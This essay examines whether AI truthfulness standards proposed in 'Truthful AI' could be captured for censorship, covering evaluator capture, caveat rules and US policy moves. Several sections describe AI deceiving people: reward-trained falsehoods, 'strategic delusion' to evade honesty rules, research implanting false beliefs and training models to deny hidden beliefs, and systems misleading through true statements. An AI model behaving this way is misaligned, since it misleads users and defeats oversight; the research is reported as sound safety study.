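# Risks that AI truthfulness standards enable censorship or political capture

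## What a truthfulness standard is and who would apply it

A truthfulness standard sets a minimum level of truthfulness for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system states. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that society hold AI systems to stricter truthfulness standards than it applies to people, and that institutions check whether the systems comply. The paper also warned that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. How serious that danger is depends a good deal on what the standard requires and who applies it.

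### Personalised falsehoods at scale

Someone who wants to deceive the public can usually either send the same message to millions of people or tailor what they say to one person at a time. Evans and colleagues expected conversational AI to remove this trade-off, because a small group could use it to hold millions of separate conversations and choose the statements most likely to convince each listener. The deception would also be harder to expose, because a system could mislead the people who know least about a topic while telling experts the truth.

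An AI system can learn to produce falsehoods without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards outputs that earn a reward. If a company rewards a system for clicks on its headlines, and false headlines draw more clicks, training will favour them. "Truthful AI" therefore leaves intention out of its definition of an AI "lie", which is a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Human laws against falsehood often require an intent to deceive, which is one reason the paper expects existing law to apply to AI systems only indirectly.

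### Truthful and honest

The proposal rests on a distinction between two properties, which Evans and colleagues write as conditionals. Let S be any statement:

- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

The authors use "belief" as a working term. They would say a system has a belief if that belief predicts the system's behaviour where it acts competently and corresponds naturally to the computations behind that behaviour.

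*Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals by Evans, illustrates the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but not truthful if it says the Earth is flat, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round because that answer scores better on a science quiz. The 2021 paper calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. An honest system that is also undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes.

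One main reason to require truthfulness rather than honesty is that an honesty rule requires somebody to find out what a system believes. A developer who wanted to escape the rule could build a system so opaque that nobody could confidently ascribe beliefs to it. Systems made of many parts raise a similar problem, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

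Researchers have since made some progress. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and scores accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the known answer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, set a harder test in *Did you lie?*, training 13 models to act on a hidden belief, such as that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. Detectors that used the models' internal activity or output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The team concluded that current detectors could not support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Four months later, *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), reported much better detection in the same setting, though these researchers also had to stipulate what would count as a belief.

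The other reason concerns incentives. A sales system might be rewarded for calling a product safe and penalized for saying anything it does not believe. It could get the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe that the product is safe. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". Training might produce it by accident, or a developer might induce it deliberately, which would be especially easy if a system's beliefs could be changed temporarily and on demand.

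In 2021 that was speculation, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *Believe It or Not* that fine-tuning a model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents could implant a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. The model used the claim in related tasks and often defended it when challenged. The method worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. It also required a separate round of training for each false claim. To remove this limitation, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one small model to treat whatever appeared inside a special tag in its prompt as fact. On simple questions about false claims it had never seen, the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. Under pressure,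 the model abandoned claims more readily than one trained on a single claim.

Both teams were building tools for safety research, and Sutradhar and Roger use "believe" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. Even so, it is now partly possible to build a model that exploits the loophole. Of the two arguments against relying on honesty, the argument that a model's beliefs can't be read looks weaker than it did in 2021, and the argument that they can be manufactured looks stronger.

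However, someone checking truthfulness has to decide what is true, such as whether the Earth is flat, while someone checking honesty only has to decide whether the system's words match its beliefs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, lists some obstacles to deciding what is true, including statements that are vague, ambiguous or subjective and questions on which experts disagree. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a long online critique of the proposal, argues that no standard can require truth at all, only "credibility", meaning that a system's statements satisfy the certification and adjudication process. That seems right for any working standard. The political problem is that if the people running the process are mistaken or partisan, a system can comply fully by repeating their error.

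### Negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues considered a rule against harmful falsehoods but rejected it. Proving harm requires tracing events well beyond the statement, and some victims never realise they were deceived. A rule about the statement alone is easier to apply. But a simple ban on false statements would not work either, so the researchers amend it in two steps.

Evaluators do not always know what is false, so the rule has to cover statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false", which the paper calls suspected falsehoods. The acceptable level of risk would vary with the setting and over time. A claim that is more likely true than false can still fail if the system presents it as near certain.

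A penalty for a false statement would be unfair if all the information available to the AI system suggested the statement was true, or if no AI system of its day could have recognised the problem. A suspected falsehood therefore counts as a negligent falsehood only if it was feasible for an AI system to recognise the likely error. The test considers the information available to the system and what contemporary AI can understand. It disregards how capable the particular system was, because otherwise companies could escape blame by deploying weak ones. It also disregards why the system made the statement.

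In the paper's example, an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, but they block only the part known as UVB. Evaluators could ask other sales systems the same question. The claim would be negligent if almost all of them gave a much more accurate answer or said that they did not know.

Comparable systems may not exist, or may all share the same incentive to exaggerate. For such cases, "Truthful AI" suggests that evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and that a group of benchmark AI systems be trained to approximate those scores. A statement would count as negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark both scored it below a set threshold. The benchmark is a weak check on the evaluators because it learns from them. If they are mistaken, it will tend to be mistaken too, and the negligence test will do little to protect a system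 that was right.

The main target is severe falsehoods, claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. The authors suggest that evaluators scoring a whole system could weight each claim by (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a larger *a* makes severe falsehoods count for more. With *a* = 1, ten half-truths of accuracy 0.5 weigh as much as five outright falsehoods. With *a* = 4, each half-truth weighs 0.0625, so all ten weigh 0.625, less than one outright falsehood.

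*Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that the severity of a falsehood is a poor basis for penalties. A company would pay the same for a trivial slip as for an equally false claim that earned it millions. A fine large enough to deter the profitable claim would make most kinds of AI uneconomic, while a smaller fine would leave the claim profitable. The objection has force, but answering it would bring back the inquiry into harm that severity-based penalties were meant to avoid.

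The standard's reach is limited in two ways. It restricts what an AI system asserts but almost never requires it to reveal anything, so a system can nearly always stay silent. It also does not apply to human speech, so people could still say what an AI system may not, which the authors count as a limit on the damage a bad standard could do. However, as the same critique points out, a system that says nothing about a danger will mislead a listener who expects to be told of any danger there is. An evaluator who tried to prevent this would have to rule on omissions as well as claims, which is a much wider power.

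### Certifiers and adjudicators

In the hat seller example, a developer builds the sales system, and a certifier tests whether it meets the standard before anyone deploys it. The hat shop, which the paper calls the "principal", decides where to use the system and may set its objectives. The shopper is the user. If she doubts the claim about ultraviolet light, she can report it to an adjudicator, who rules on that statement or on the system as a whole. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and some may go unfilled. Blame for a negligent falsehood would fall on the developer or the principal, depending on whose failure mostly caused it.

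A certifier needs thorough access to the system before deployment and some assurance that the developer will deploy the same system it submitted. An adjudicator needs recordings of what the system said, including the surrounding context, and the ability to punish violations. Evans and colleagues leave open who would do this work. They mention new organisations, existing standards bodies, units inside the companies that run large platforms, and decentralised arrangements like Wikipedia.

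They distinguish how each job could go wrong. Certification could stifle innovation if certifiers did not know how to assess a new kind of system, and someone could abuse it to require "brainwashed" systems. A certifier might, for instance, refuse to pass any system that contradicted an official position. That would shape every later answer on the subject, and users would see systems agreeing with one another but no ruling they could object to. The experiments on implanted beliefs suggest that a developer under such pressure could train a system to reason from the required claim, at least if the claim were not blatantly absurd.

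Adjudication acts on one statement at a time, and the authors fear it could be used to censor individual claims. When an adjudicator penalises a statement, other developers learn to keep their systems from repeating it. If the adjudicator publishes its rulings, this is probably the easier abuse to notice, since each ruling identifies the penalised claim. Adjudication is also the more precise tool for suppressing a single embarrassing fact.

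It also matters whether compliance is optional. Under an optional standard, developers apply for a certificate because customers want truthful systems, and the certifying body can withdraw it if a system later fails. A mandatory standard applies by default to every system in an app store, an industry, a whole country or some other domain, with licensed exceptions for purposes such as research. Evans and colleagues observe that applying a standard to a broader domain could bring greater benefits but also carries a larger risk of harmful overregulation.

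A voluntary standard could work much like a mandatory one. According to the proposal, certification only works if people treat certified systems differently from others, for example by using personal AI assistants that flag or filter out messages from uncertified systems. If most people used such assistants, systems would need the nominally optional certificate to reach an audience.

In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an October 2021 question-and-answer session, the authors said they expected some regulation if AI systems repeatedly deceived people in new ways, but had not yet identified any they would push for. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a report on a policy roundtable, says participants were generally more interested in risks specific to particular sectors than in broad "truthfulness obligations". It adds that measures dictating standards or sources for identifying misinformation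 would probably face significant challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US.

### How the paper counts the costs

Section 3.3 of *Truthful AI* deals with costs, but only those of standards that work as intended. Evans and colleagues name three.

- **Lost beneficial falsehoods.** Fiction survives, because a system can announce that it is telling a story. A white lie about a haircut does not, and neither does a falsehood that protects a whistleblower, since these work only on a listener who is unaware of them. The authors' remedies are consistent refusal to answer, social norms against prying, and tightly controlled exceptions, such as a court order for undercover police work.
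- **Rare, large harms.** People who trust AI systems more will stake more on what they say, so a falsehood that slips through can do greater damage. The authors reply that total harm would plausibly still fall, and that high-stakes uses call for extra checks in any case.
- **Compliance and enforcement.** Somebody has to pay for developing truthful systems and for running the institutions that judge them. Standards could begin leniently and tighten as the technology improves, which would keep most uses affordable.

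This list leaves out censorship and ossification, the hardening of past rulings about truth. The paper discusses them in Section 6.2, on how standards could go awry. The separation is reasonable, because the ongoing drawbacks of a sound institution differ from the chance of ending up with an unsound one. But it limits the paper's conclusion that the benefits plausibly outweigh the remaining drawbacks, because that conclusion assumes good implementation and gives no weight to capture.

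The gap matters most for the political benefits. Evans and colleagues expect truthful AI to help counter propaganda and inform voters, but they acknowledge that this may require AI systems to speak on controversial topics, where powerful groups might try to control what counts as truthful. They add that much of the value of truthful AI doesn't depend on controversial topics. For example, an AI system can help look for a cancer cure without taking a position on which religion is true.

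## Deciding what is false when people disagree

Some claims are settled and anyone can check them, such as the last day to register to vote. An evaluator who rules on such deadlines has little room to censor anyone. Other claims are uncertain but can be given a probability, such as whether it will rain on a given day next year. Contested claims are those that informed people disagree about, or that powerful groups want settled their way. Most of the danger, and most of the criticism of the 2021 proposal, concerns these claims.

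### Voting rules as a test of settled claims

AI systems still get many settled facts wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers copied voters' questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics stated a fact that was wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

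*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the study for the US broadcaster NPR. NPR also pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates and got lists from four of them. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found those responses similar to Claude's web responses. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection applies more to NPR's attempts to get recommendations than to questions copied from autocomplete.

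A truthfulness standard works well for errors like these because the correct deadline is public. If one chatbot gives it and another does not, an evaluator can fairly call the error negligent without taking a political side. An error is negligent if an AI system of its day could feasibly have recognised it.

Even here, the evaluator makes choices. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a nonprofit's study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure includes incomplete answers, which a rule against falsehoods would mostly not cover. The study also included popular lines of attack on Democratic candidates, and Gardner mentions no matching set for Republicans. An adjudicator who took up complaints from only one party could produce a slanted record even if every ruling were correct.

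Some checkable claims are also politically charged. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Evans and colleagues give the example of evolution and intelligent design, where the evidence is clear but powerful interests may try to influence the evaluators.

### Claims open to a probability

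An evaluator can judge a claim about a place's weather on a particular day next year by comparing it with the usual weather there. Similarly, an evaluator can compare a claim about who is winning an election with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Bot Mutiny notes that all the chatbots in the nonprofit's study commonly cited these markets when asked who was winning a race. Evans and colleagues had suggested that AI systems and evaluators might both treat a subsidised prediction market as a trusted source.

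Evaluators can judge a claim negligent even when it is stated as a probability. In the paper's example, an AI system announces that it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. The number expresses uncertainty, but the system presents it as an estimate that no further evidence would change. Evaluators could call the claim negligent whether they thought 72% was too high or too low.

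The one exemption is for a system that comes closer to the evaluators' scores than the benchmark AI, which is trained to approximate them. If the evaluators put a probability at 80% and the benchmark AI puts it at 60%, a system that says 70% has not been negligent.

People can eventually check predictions against what happened. If a system is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The same record of outcomes would show which evaluators were consistently wrong. For many contested claims, no such record exists, or people disagree about how to interpret it.

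### The minimum wage and the caveat rule

Evans and colleagues' main example of a contested question is how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. People confidently give contradictory answers without either side making an obvious error. The authors suggest that evaluators could penalise an overconfident answer, such as "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment", but allow a sufficiently tentative one. For example, a system could say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently.

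An AI system could also stay with facts that are easier to verify. It might report every survey of economists on the subject and summarise the main arguments, as a well-informed journalist would. It could still pick its evidence selectively, but the user could ask what it had left out.

Evans and colleagues extend this tolerance to questions that seem settled, because evaluators can be wrong about those too. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that most people and almost every scientist disagree. It could even warn that the adjudicator would probably judge its next statement false, then make the statement so that people can reassess it. If a standard banned an opinion no matter what caveats came with it, the authors would take that as a warning that the standard was going in a bad direction.

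They raise two worries about the rule. The first is that AI systems might add caveats to everything, and people would come to ignore the caveats as they ignore companies' terms of service. The authors expect users to find this irritating and to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly, which would give developers a reason to build such systems. The second worry is that a highly skilled deceiver could mislead some people even while sounding unsure. To address this, the authors suggest requiring a system to state the consensus position whenever it disagrees with the consensus.

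That requirement is a reasonable protection for users, but it means evaluators must also decide what the consensus is, whose opinion counts towards it and how much doubt a speaker must express. A captured evaluator could leave the caveat rule unchanged but judge every caveat too weak.

### Who decides that a question is open?

One commenter on the proposal objected that people often disagree about whether a claim is controversial. Partisans may see an opposing view as bad faith or hate speech, and reject it even when it is stated with caveats. The minimum wage is a mild case because both sides generally accept that it is open to debate.

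The commenter also doubted that evaluators would use their discretion fairly, and compared two ratings by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. It gave a rating of false to Donald Trump's claim that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and half true to Joe Biden's claim that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you". Taken literally, both claims rule out any exceptions, but there were exceptions to both. One respondent argued that a smaller difference in treatment than PolitiFact's was justified, because "whatsoever" rules out a loose reading, while "cannot" may be shorthand for a rule of thumb. The commenter answered that "cannot" is if anything the stronger word, since it means that something is impossible.

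Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators judge an ambiguous statement by scoring the accuracy of each reading, weighting each score by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way, and adding up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict reading scores 0.1 and a loose one 0.8. If the evaluator thinks 40% of listeners take the strict reading and the rest take the loose one, the statement scores 0.52. If the evaluator thinks 80% take the strict reading, it scores 0.24. With a threshold of 0.4, the statement passes under the first estimate and fails under the second. The procedure makes the estimate visible, which helps anyone who wants to challenge it, but a biased evaluator could still choose the weights.

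Defenders replied that critics of fact-checkers tend to pick out particular mistakes, and that it is fairer to compare an institution's whole record, including easy questions, with the record of the alternatives. They added that AI systems give false answers to many uncontroversial questions, as the voting results from 2026 confirm. These errors support a narrow standard but give little reason to trust evaluators with contested claims.

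Another commenter argued that such a standard would enforce majority belief and call it truth. If a 16th-century society had used the same methods, its AI system would have recommended leeches for a fever. The caveat rule partly addresses this objection, because a dissenting system could have said that leeches do not work and that nearly all physicians disagreed. But a patient would have had little reason to believe the system over the physicians, and the system would have risked a penalty if it had stated the truth as confidently as was warranted.

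The online critique that prefers the word "credibility" to "truth" makes a related argument about "cherished illusions", false beliefs that almost everyone holds and badly wants to keep. If 95% of people hold such a belief and cannot bear to consider the opposite, a company whose AI system correctly contradicts them will face a public outcry. The critique expects both companies and standards committees to learn to avoid wildly unpopular truths. This could lead to further falsehoods, because a system that must be consistent may have to deny other facts that conflict with the illusion. If the system is allowed to be inconsistent, the inconsistency amounts to an admission that the belief is false.

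This can happen without anyone capturing the evaluator. A decentralised body would face the same pressure, because its members share the public's illusions.

### Misleading people with true statements

The same critique argues that a standard for individual statements misses many forms of deception. Suppose a user already believes P, and an evaluator would call "P and Q" a negligent falsehood. A system could get the user to believe both by saying only Q. Several systems could also mislead the user together, each making a statement that passes on its own. A system could also say something true that predictably leads the user to a false conclusion, or influence the user through fiction, which makes no explicit claims about the world.

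Caveats can mislead too. If a system known for its expertise says it has no idea about some question, listeners may infer that the question is much harder than it looks. If its "very low confidence" claims turn out right 80% of the time, people may learn to read those words as meaning about 80%. Many people may also use software that shortens AI answers and removes the caveats, so the text they read would differ from the text that passed evaluation.

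The critique concludes that a narrow standard might do more harm than good. A system trained to get its way, and barred from 95% of its deceptive methods, may use the remaining 5% more often, and users would trust it more because it had passed an evaluation. According to the critique, too little trust in AI is better than too much, since the economic cost of excessive distrust tends to correct it. It recommends showing users the worst manipulation that a standard allows, ideally by letting them experience it when the stakes are low.

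Evans and colleagues anticipated some of this. Their main remedy, "truthfulness amplification", is to ask the system further questions. A user can ask whether a day of their own research would change their view much, or whether an independent firm of auditors would judge the last three minutes of conversation misleading. If the firm has published such judgements, a false answer about what it would say may itself be recognisable as false.

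The critique replies that most users will not ask such questions consistently, and that a system which knows its user well can save its deceptions for when the user won't check. It concedes that a low rate of detection might be enough if the penalties were high.

The obvious alternative is to judge a statement by its effect on the listener's beliefs. That would catch more deception, but almost any statement misleads someone about something. For example, a remark that makes a stranger sound eccentric may improve some of the listener's guesses about him and worsen others. To call the remark misleading, an evaluator must decide which of those guesses matter. According to the critique, this comes close to telling people what ought to matter to them, and banning every misleading statement would feel like top-down control of opinion. The objection that a standard is too weak therefore conflicts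 with the objection that it invites censorship, because a remedy for misleading truths would need an evaluator with much wider discretion, and such an evaluator would be more worth capturing.

### How penalties chill true statements

A developer that fears high penalties may withhold lawful or true statements, an effect known as chilling. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

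Suppose a developer gains *v* when its system makes a certain statement, and pays a penalty *P* if an adjudicator rules the statement false, which happens with probability *q*. A developer that cares only about its expected return allows the statement if *v* > *qP*. Suppose the statement is true and *P* is 20.

| Version of the true statement | Gain *v* | Chance of a false ruling *q* | Expected penalty *qP* | Developer's choice |
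|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | 0.20 | 4 | Withhold |
| Caveated | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Allow |
| Caveated, less tolerant adjudicator | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1 | Withhold |

The caveated version is worth less to the developer because users find it less useful. The developer will keep it only while *q*, the chance that it is wrongly penalised, stays below 0.03. Even an adjudicator who wrongly penalised only one caveated truth in 20 would therefore lead the developer to remove it. The developer would do so before any ruling, so the public would have no ruling to object to.

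Lower penalties would help both true and false statements. With *P* below 5, the developer would allow even the confident version. But suppose a lie is worth 10 to the developer and adjudicators would catch it 90% of the time. A penalty of 20 would deter the lie because the expected penalty is 18, which is more than the lie is worth, while a penalty of 5 would reduce the expected penalty to 4.5 and fail to deter it.

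Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators treat many judgements as provisional, keep re-examining them, and where feasible reverse a penalty if the statement turns out to be true. In the example, the developer would allow the confident statement only if it expected more than three-quarters of wrongful penalties to be reversed. That threshold would be higher if a late refund did not make up for the whole loss.

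The calculation also leaves out the public's interest, since *v* measures only what the developer gains. A warning may greatly benefit the people who hear it but bring almost no benefit to the company whose system gives it. Public anger can also hurt the developer even when *q* is zero, so a cherished illusion could survive under a perfectly fair adjudicator.

Evans and colleagues use two examples to explain why some industries might oppose high truthfulness standards. A car manufacturer could easily let an AI system state a vehicle's average fuel consumption. A public health agency that wanted its AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have had more difficulty, because that claim was harder to verify. The second example also shows how much *q* depends on the evaluator's sources. An adjudicator who deferred to an official body that had not yet accepted airborne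 spread might have ruled against a correct warning. The agency could have added that other authorities disagreed, but people would have found that warning easier to ignore.

### Truthfulness training and political slant

A standard might also favour one political side even if nobody fears a penalty or intends a bias. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested what happens when developers train reward models for truthfulness on mostly apolitical facts. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers that score well.

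The team trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into falsehoods, which Evans helped to create.
- FEVER, a collection of claims about people, places and other subjects, drawn from Wikipedia.
- SciQ, a set of science questions.
- About 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that the team generated with GPT-4 and Gemini.

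The study used three sizes of model, for 12 combinations in total. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The effect was fairly small and varied by topic. A regression estimated the lean at 0.05 points of reward, compared with 0.52 for three existing reward models trained on human preferences. The comparison is rough because these figures probably describe a single baseline topic rather than an average, and the two groups of models may use different scales. With the regression's topic terms added, the lean was 0.23 to the left on labour unions, 0.01 to the left on the minimum wage and 0.15 to the right on the death penalty.

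Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the political lean. Political content in the training data was unlikely to be the cause, because they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training. The other possible cause was style. For example, a model might confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if both used "not" more often. To test this, they trained a much simpler model that used only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts but no clear match on the other three datasets, so style does not seem to explain most of the result.

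Fulay and colleagues did not establish what caused the lean, but they suggested that models may learn during initial training how politicised certain issues are. They also could not rule out that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the political statements, phrased the two sides in systematically different ways. Many of the statement pairs express values, such as whether abortion should be legal, so a higher score for one side does not show that it is more accurate. The largest truth-trained model had 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026.

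The benchmark AI would help evaluators identify negligent falsehoods, but they could train it entirely on uncontroversial facts and still find that it favoured one side on contested questions. The disadvantaged side could then cite that measurement when calling the evaluators biased, and a government that shared its views would have a reason to replace the evaluators.

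## Government control of the evaluators

A government that dislikes an evaluator's rulings can replace the people who make them, but an evaluator can also go wrong without such interference. Evans and colleagues name incompetence, politicisation, ossification and capture as possible causes of harmful standards.

Suppose an AI system correctly tells a town's residents that a factory is polluting their water, and an evaluator rules the statement false. If the evaluator's chemist misread the samples, the cause is incompetence. If its members voted with their parties, the evaluator is politicised, though nobody controls it. If the ministry that owns the factory picked the members for their loyalty, the ministry has captured the evaluator. The ruling might also have ossified, if it dates from before the pollution began and nobody will look at newer samples. Better chemists would fix the incompetence,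 but they might only help a captured evaluator defend its rulings.

### From sympathetic judges to controls on people

Evans and colleagues expect these failures to occur together. In their example, someone in a politicised domain appoints sympathetic judges, who may be people or AI systems. The judges' bias can persist after they leave, because later judges may cite their rulings as precedent, or the evaluator may rely on AI systems that it earlier judged truthful. A new government could dismiss everyone who ruled on the factory and still inherit an AI evaluator that scores pollution claims as false.

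The controls might later extend to human speech. The standard covers only what AI systems state, but the paper describes a possible society that expects people to have their AI assistants affirm everything they say. Whoever judged the assistants' statements would then also be judging what people say. This step is more speculative than the others because it requires a new social norm, while biased appointments and reliance on precedent already occur in existing institutions.

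The argument that a truthfulness standard invites capture has four premises:

1. Someone must rule on whether AI systems' statements are true.
2. Some of those rulings are worth controlling.
3. People in power can control whoever makes them.
4. The rulings shape what many people hear.

If all four premises hold, people in power have a reason to take over the evaluators and the means to do it, and success would give them influence over public opinion. Each of the paper's safeguards weakens at least one of these premises.

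### What the safeguards can do

If AI systems avoid controversial topics, evaluators have fewer rulings to make, and many of the rulings that a government would most want to control are no longer needed. Evans and colleagues suggest that one "impartial" standard might cover systems that largely avoid controversy, while a weaker standard covers systems that comment on it with caveats. People could then distrust the weaker standard without losing faith in the impartial one. They illustrate how trust can collapse with Fox News, which lost the confidence of some Trump supporters when it called the 2020 election for Joe Biden. But a powerful candidate can make an ordinary fact, such as who won an election, controversial by disputing it, so politicians can add to the topics that a cautious system has to avoid.

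There is also less reason to control a ruling that will not last. Under the proposal, many rulings would be provisional, and evaluators would rely on external evidence rather than precedent. Both measures protect well against ossification but less well against capture, because the captured evaluator would be the one re-examining the evidence.

Publishing evaluators' decisions makes government control of them harder to hide. Under the paper's proposal, developers could present evidence for a disputed statement, and evaluators would explain at least some decisions in detail and publish as much of the exchange as possible. This helps if a court, a newspaper or a rival party can act on what is published, but it does little to restrain a government that controls those too.

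Opt-in standards make it less likely that an evaluator's rulings will reach many people, because users could ignore an evaluator they distrusted. This protection is weaker if popular software filters out uncertified systems or if the government is a large customer.

Decentralised evaluators are meant to be harder to control. Evans and colleagues mention Wikipedia, open-source software projects and prediction markets, whose many contributors may live far apart and be hard to identify. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter called this too optimistic, citing widespread complaints of left-wing bias in Wikipedia and academia. The commenter argued that open-source projects and prediction markets do better only because people soon find out whether code works or a forecast was right, whereas no market can settle what causes differences in outcomes between two social groups.

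One author agreed that the distinction was useful and replied that capture is a matter of degree. A somewhat biased evaluator would probably still give sound answers about engineering, or about whether someone will regret renting a particular flat. The commenter still worried that a system trained by a biased evaluator may no longer be trying to tell the truth, and might manipulate important answers that have no obvious connection to politics. This is possible but speculative. The author suggested measuring how many of an evaluator's answers are wrong because of bias, which is a more practical place to start.

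### Five evaluators under one government

The paper also suggests having several evaluators, so that no single actor can easily control them all. But it notes that having more evaluators makes it more likely that some group captures at least one.

If five evaluators each have a 0.2 probability of capture and the risks are independent, the chance that all five are captured is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The chance that at least three are captured is 5.8%, and the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

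The relevant figure depends on how society combines the rulings. If one adverse ruling is enough to penalise a statement, a single captured evaluator can censor it, so having five evaluators is riskier than having one. If a majority must agree, the risk falls from 20% to 5.8%. If approval from any one evaluator is enough, a government must capture all five to censor a statement, but only one to get propaganda approved.

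These figures assume that the evaluators' risks are independent, which is unrealistic when they all answer to the same government. They may share an appointing minister, a funder and a legislature that can rewrite their powers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government takes over all five at once, and that otherwise each faces a separate risk of about 11%. Each evaluator's overall risk is still 20%, but the joint risks change considerably.

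| Captured evaluators | Independent risks | One government may take all five |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 10% |
| Three or more | 5.8% | 11% |
| At least one | 67% | 50% |

The same problem affects AI evaluators. Evans and colleagues hope that many of the evaluators' individual biases will cancel out if different developers build them, but developers who must all satisfy the same ministry will tend to share its bias.

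Evaluators that served different political groups would be more independent and would protect against a single censor, but people would share less of a common picture of the world. One participant in the online discussion welcomed evaluators across the whole spectrum of belief, because a system's certificates would then show its position on that spectrum. Another feared a divided internet in which each major ideology had its own censorship and propaganda. An author replied that standards could be voluntary and that people could choose among competing evaluators. The critic answered that individual choice alone would produce this division, and that most people, who don't fully agree with any major ideology, would have to put up with some propaganda whichever one they chose.

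### Federal purchasing and the Missouri letters

The US has no truthfulness standard of the kind the paper proposed, but since 2025 several officials have claimed authority to judge whether chatbots are accurate or neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Its ideological neutrality principle forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

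The truth-seeking principle is close to what Evans and colleagues wanted, but the order's description of ideology creates a difficulty. In joint comments, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) pointed out that the order lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" as objectionable. Unconscious bias is partly a question for psychologists. If a model accurately summarised their research, it might satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but its vendor might still worry that it violated the neutrality principle.

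The order allows vendors to comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. In December 2025 guidance, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors. The three groups accept that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally choose what speech to adopt. The order could still affect the models the public uses, because a company may find it cheaper to change a model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for federal agencies.

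Also in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might be deceptive under consumer protection law and demanded information about how the companies produced them. Such a ranking depends on how one weighs each president's words and policies, so an evaluator could not prove it false as they could a wrong voting deadline. The letters only began an inquiry, but a company that wanted to avoid another could stop its chatbot from ranking presidents.

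### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, proposed a broader version of this theory on 1 July 2026. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, had directed the agency to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". According to the FTC's announcement (2026), the proposal would treat a company as potentially deceptive if it distorted its system's outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives.

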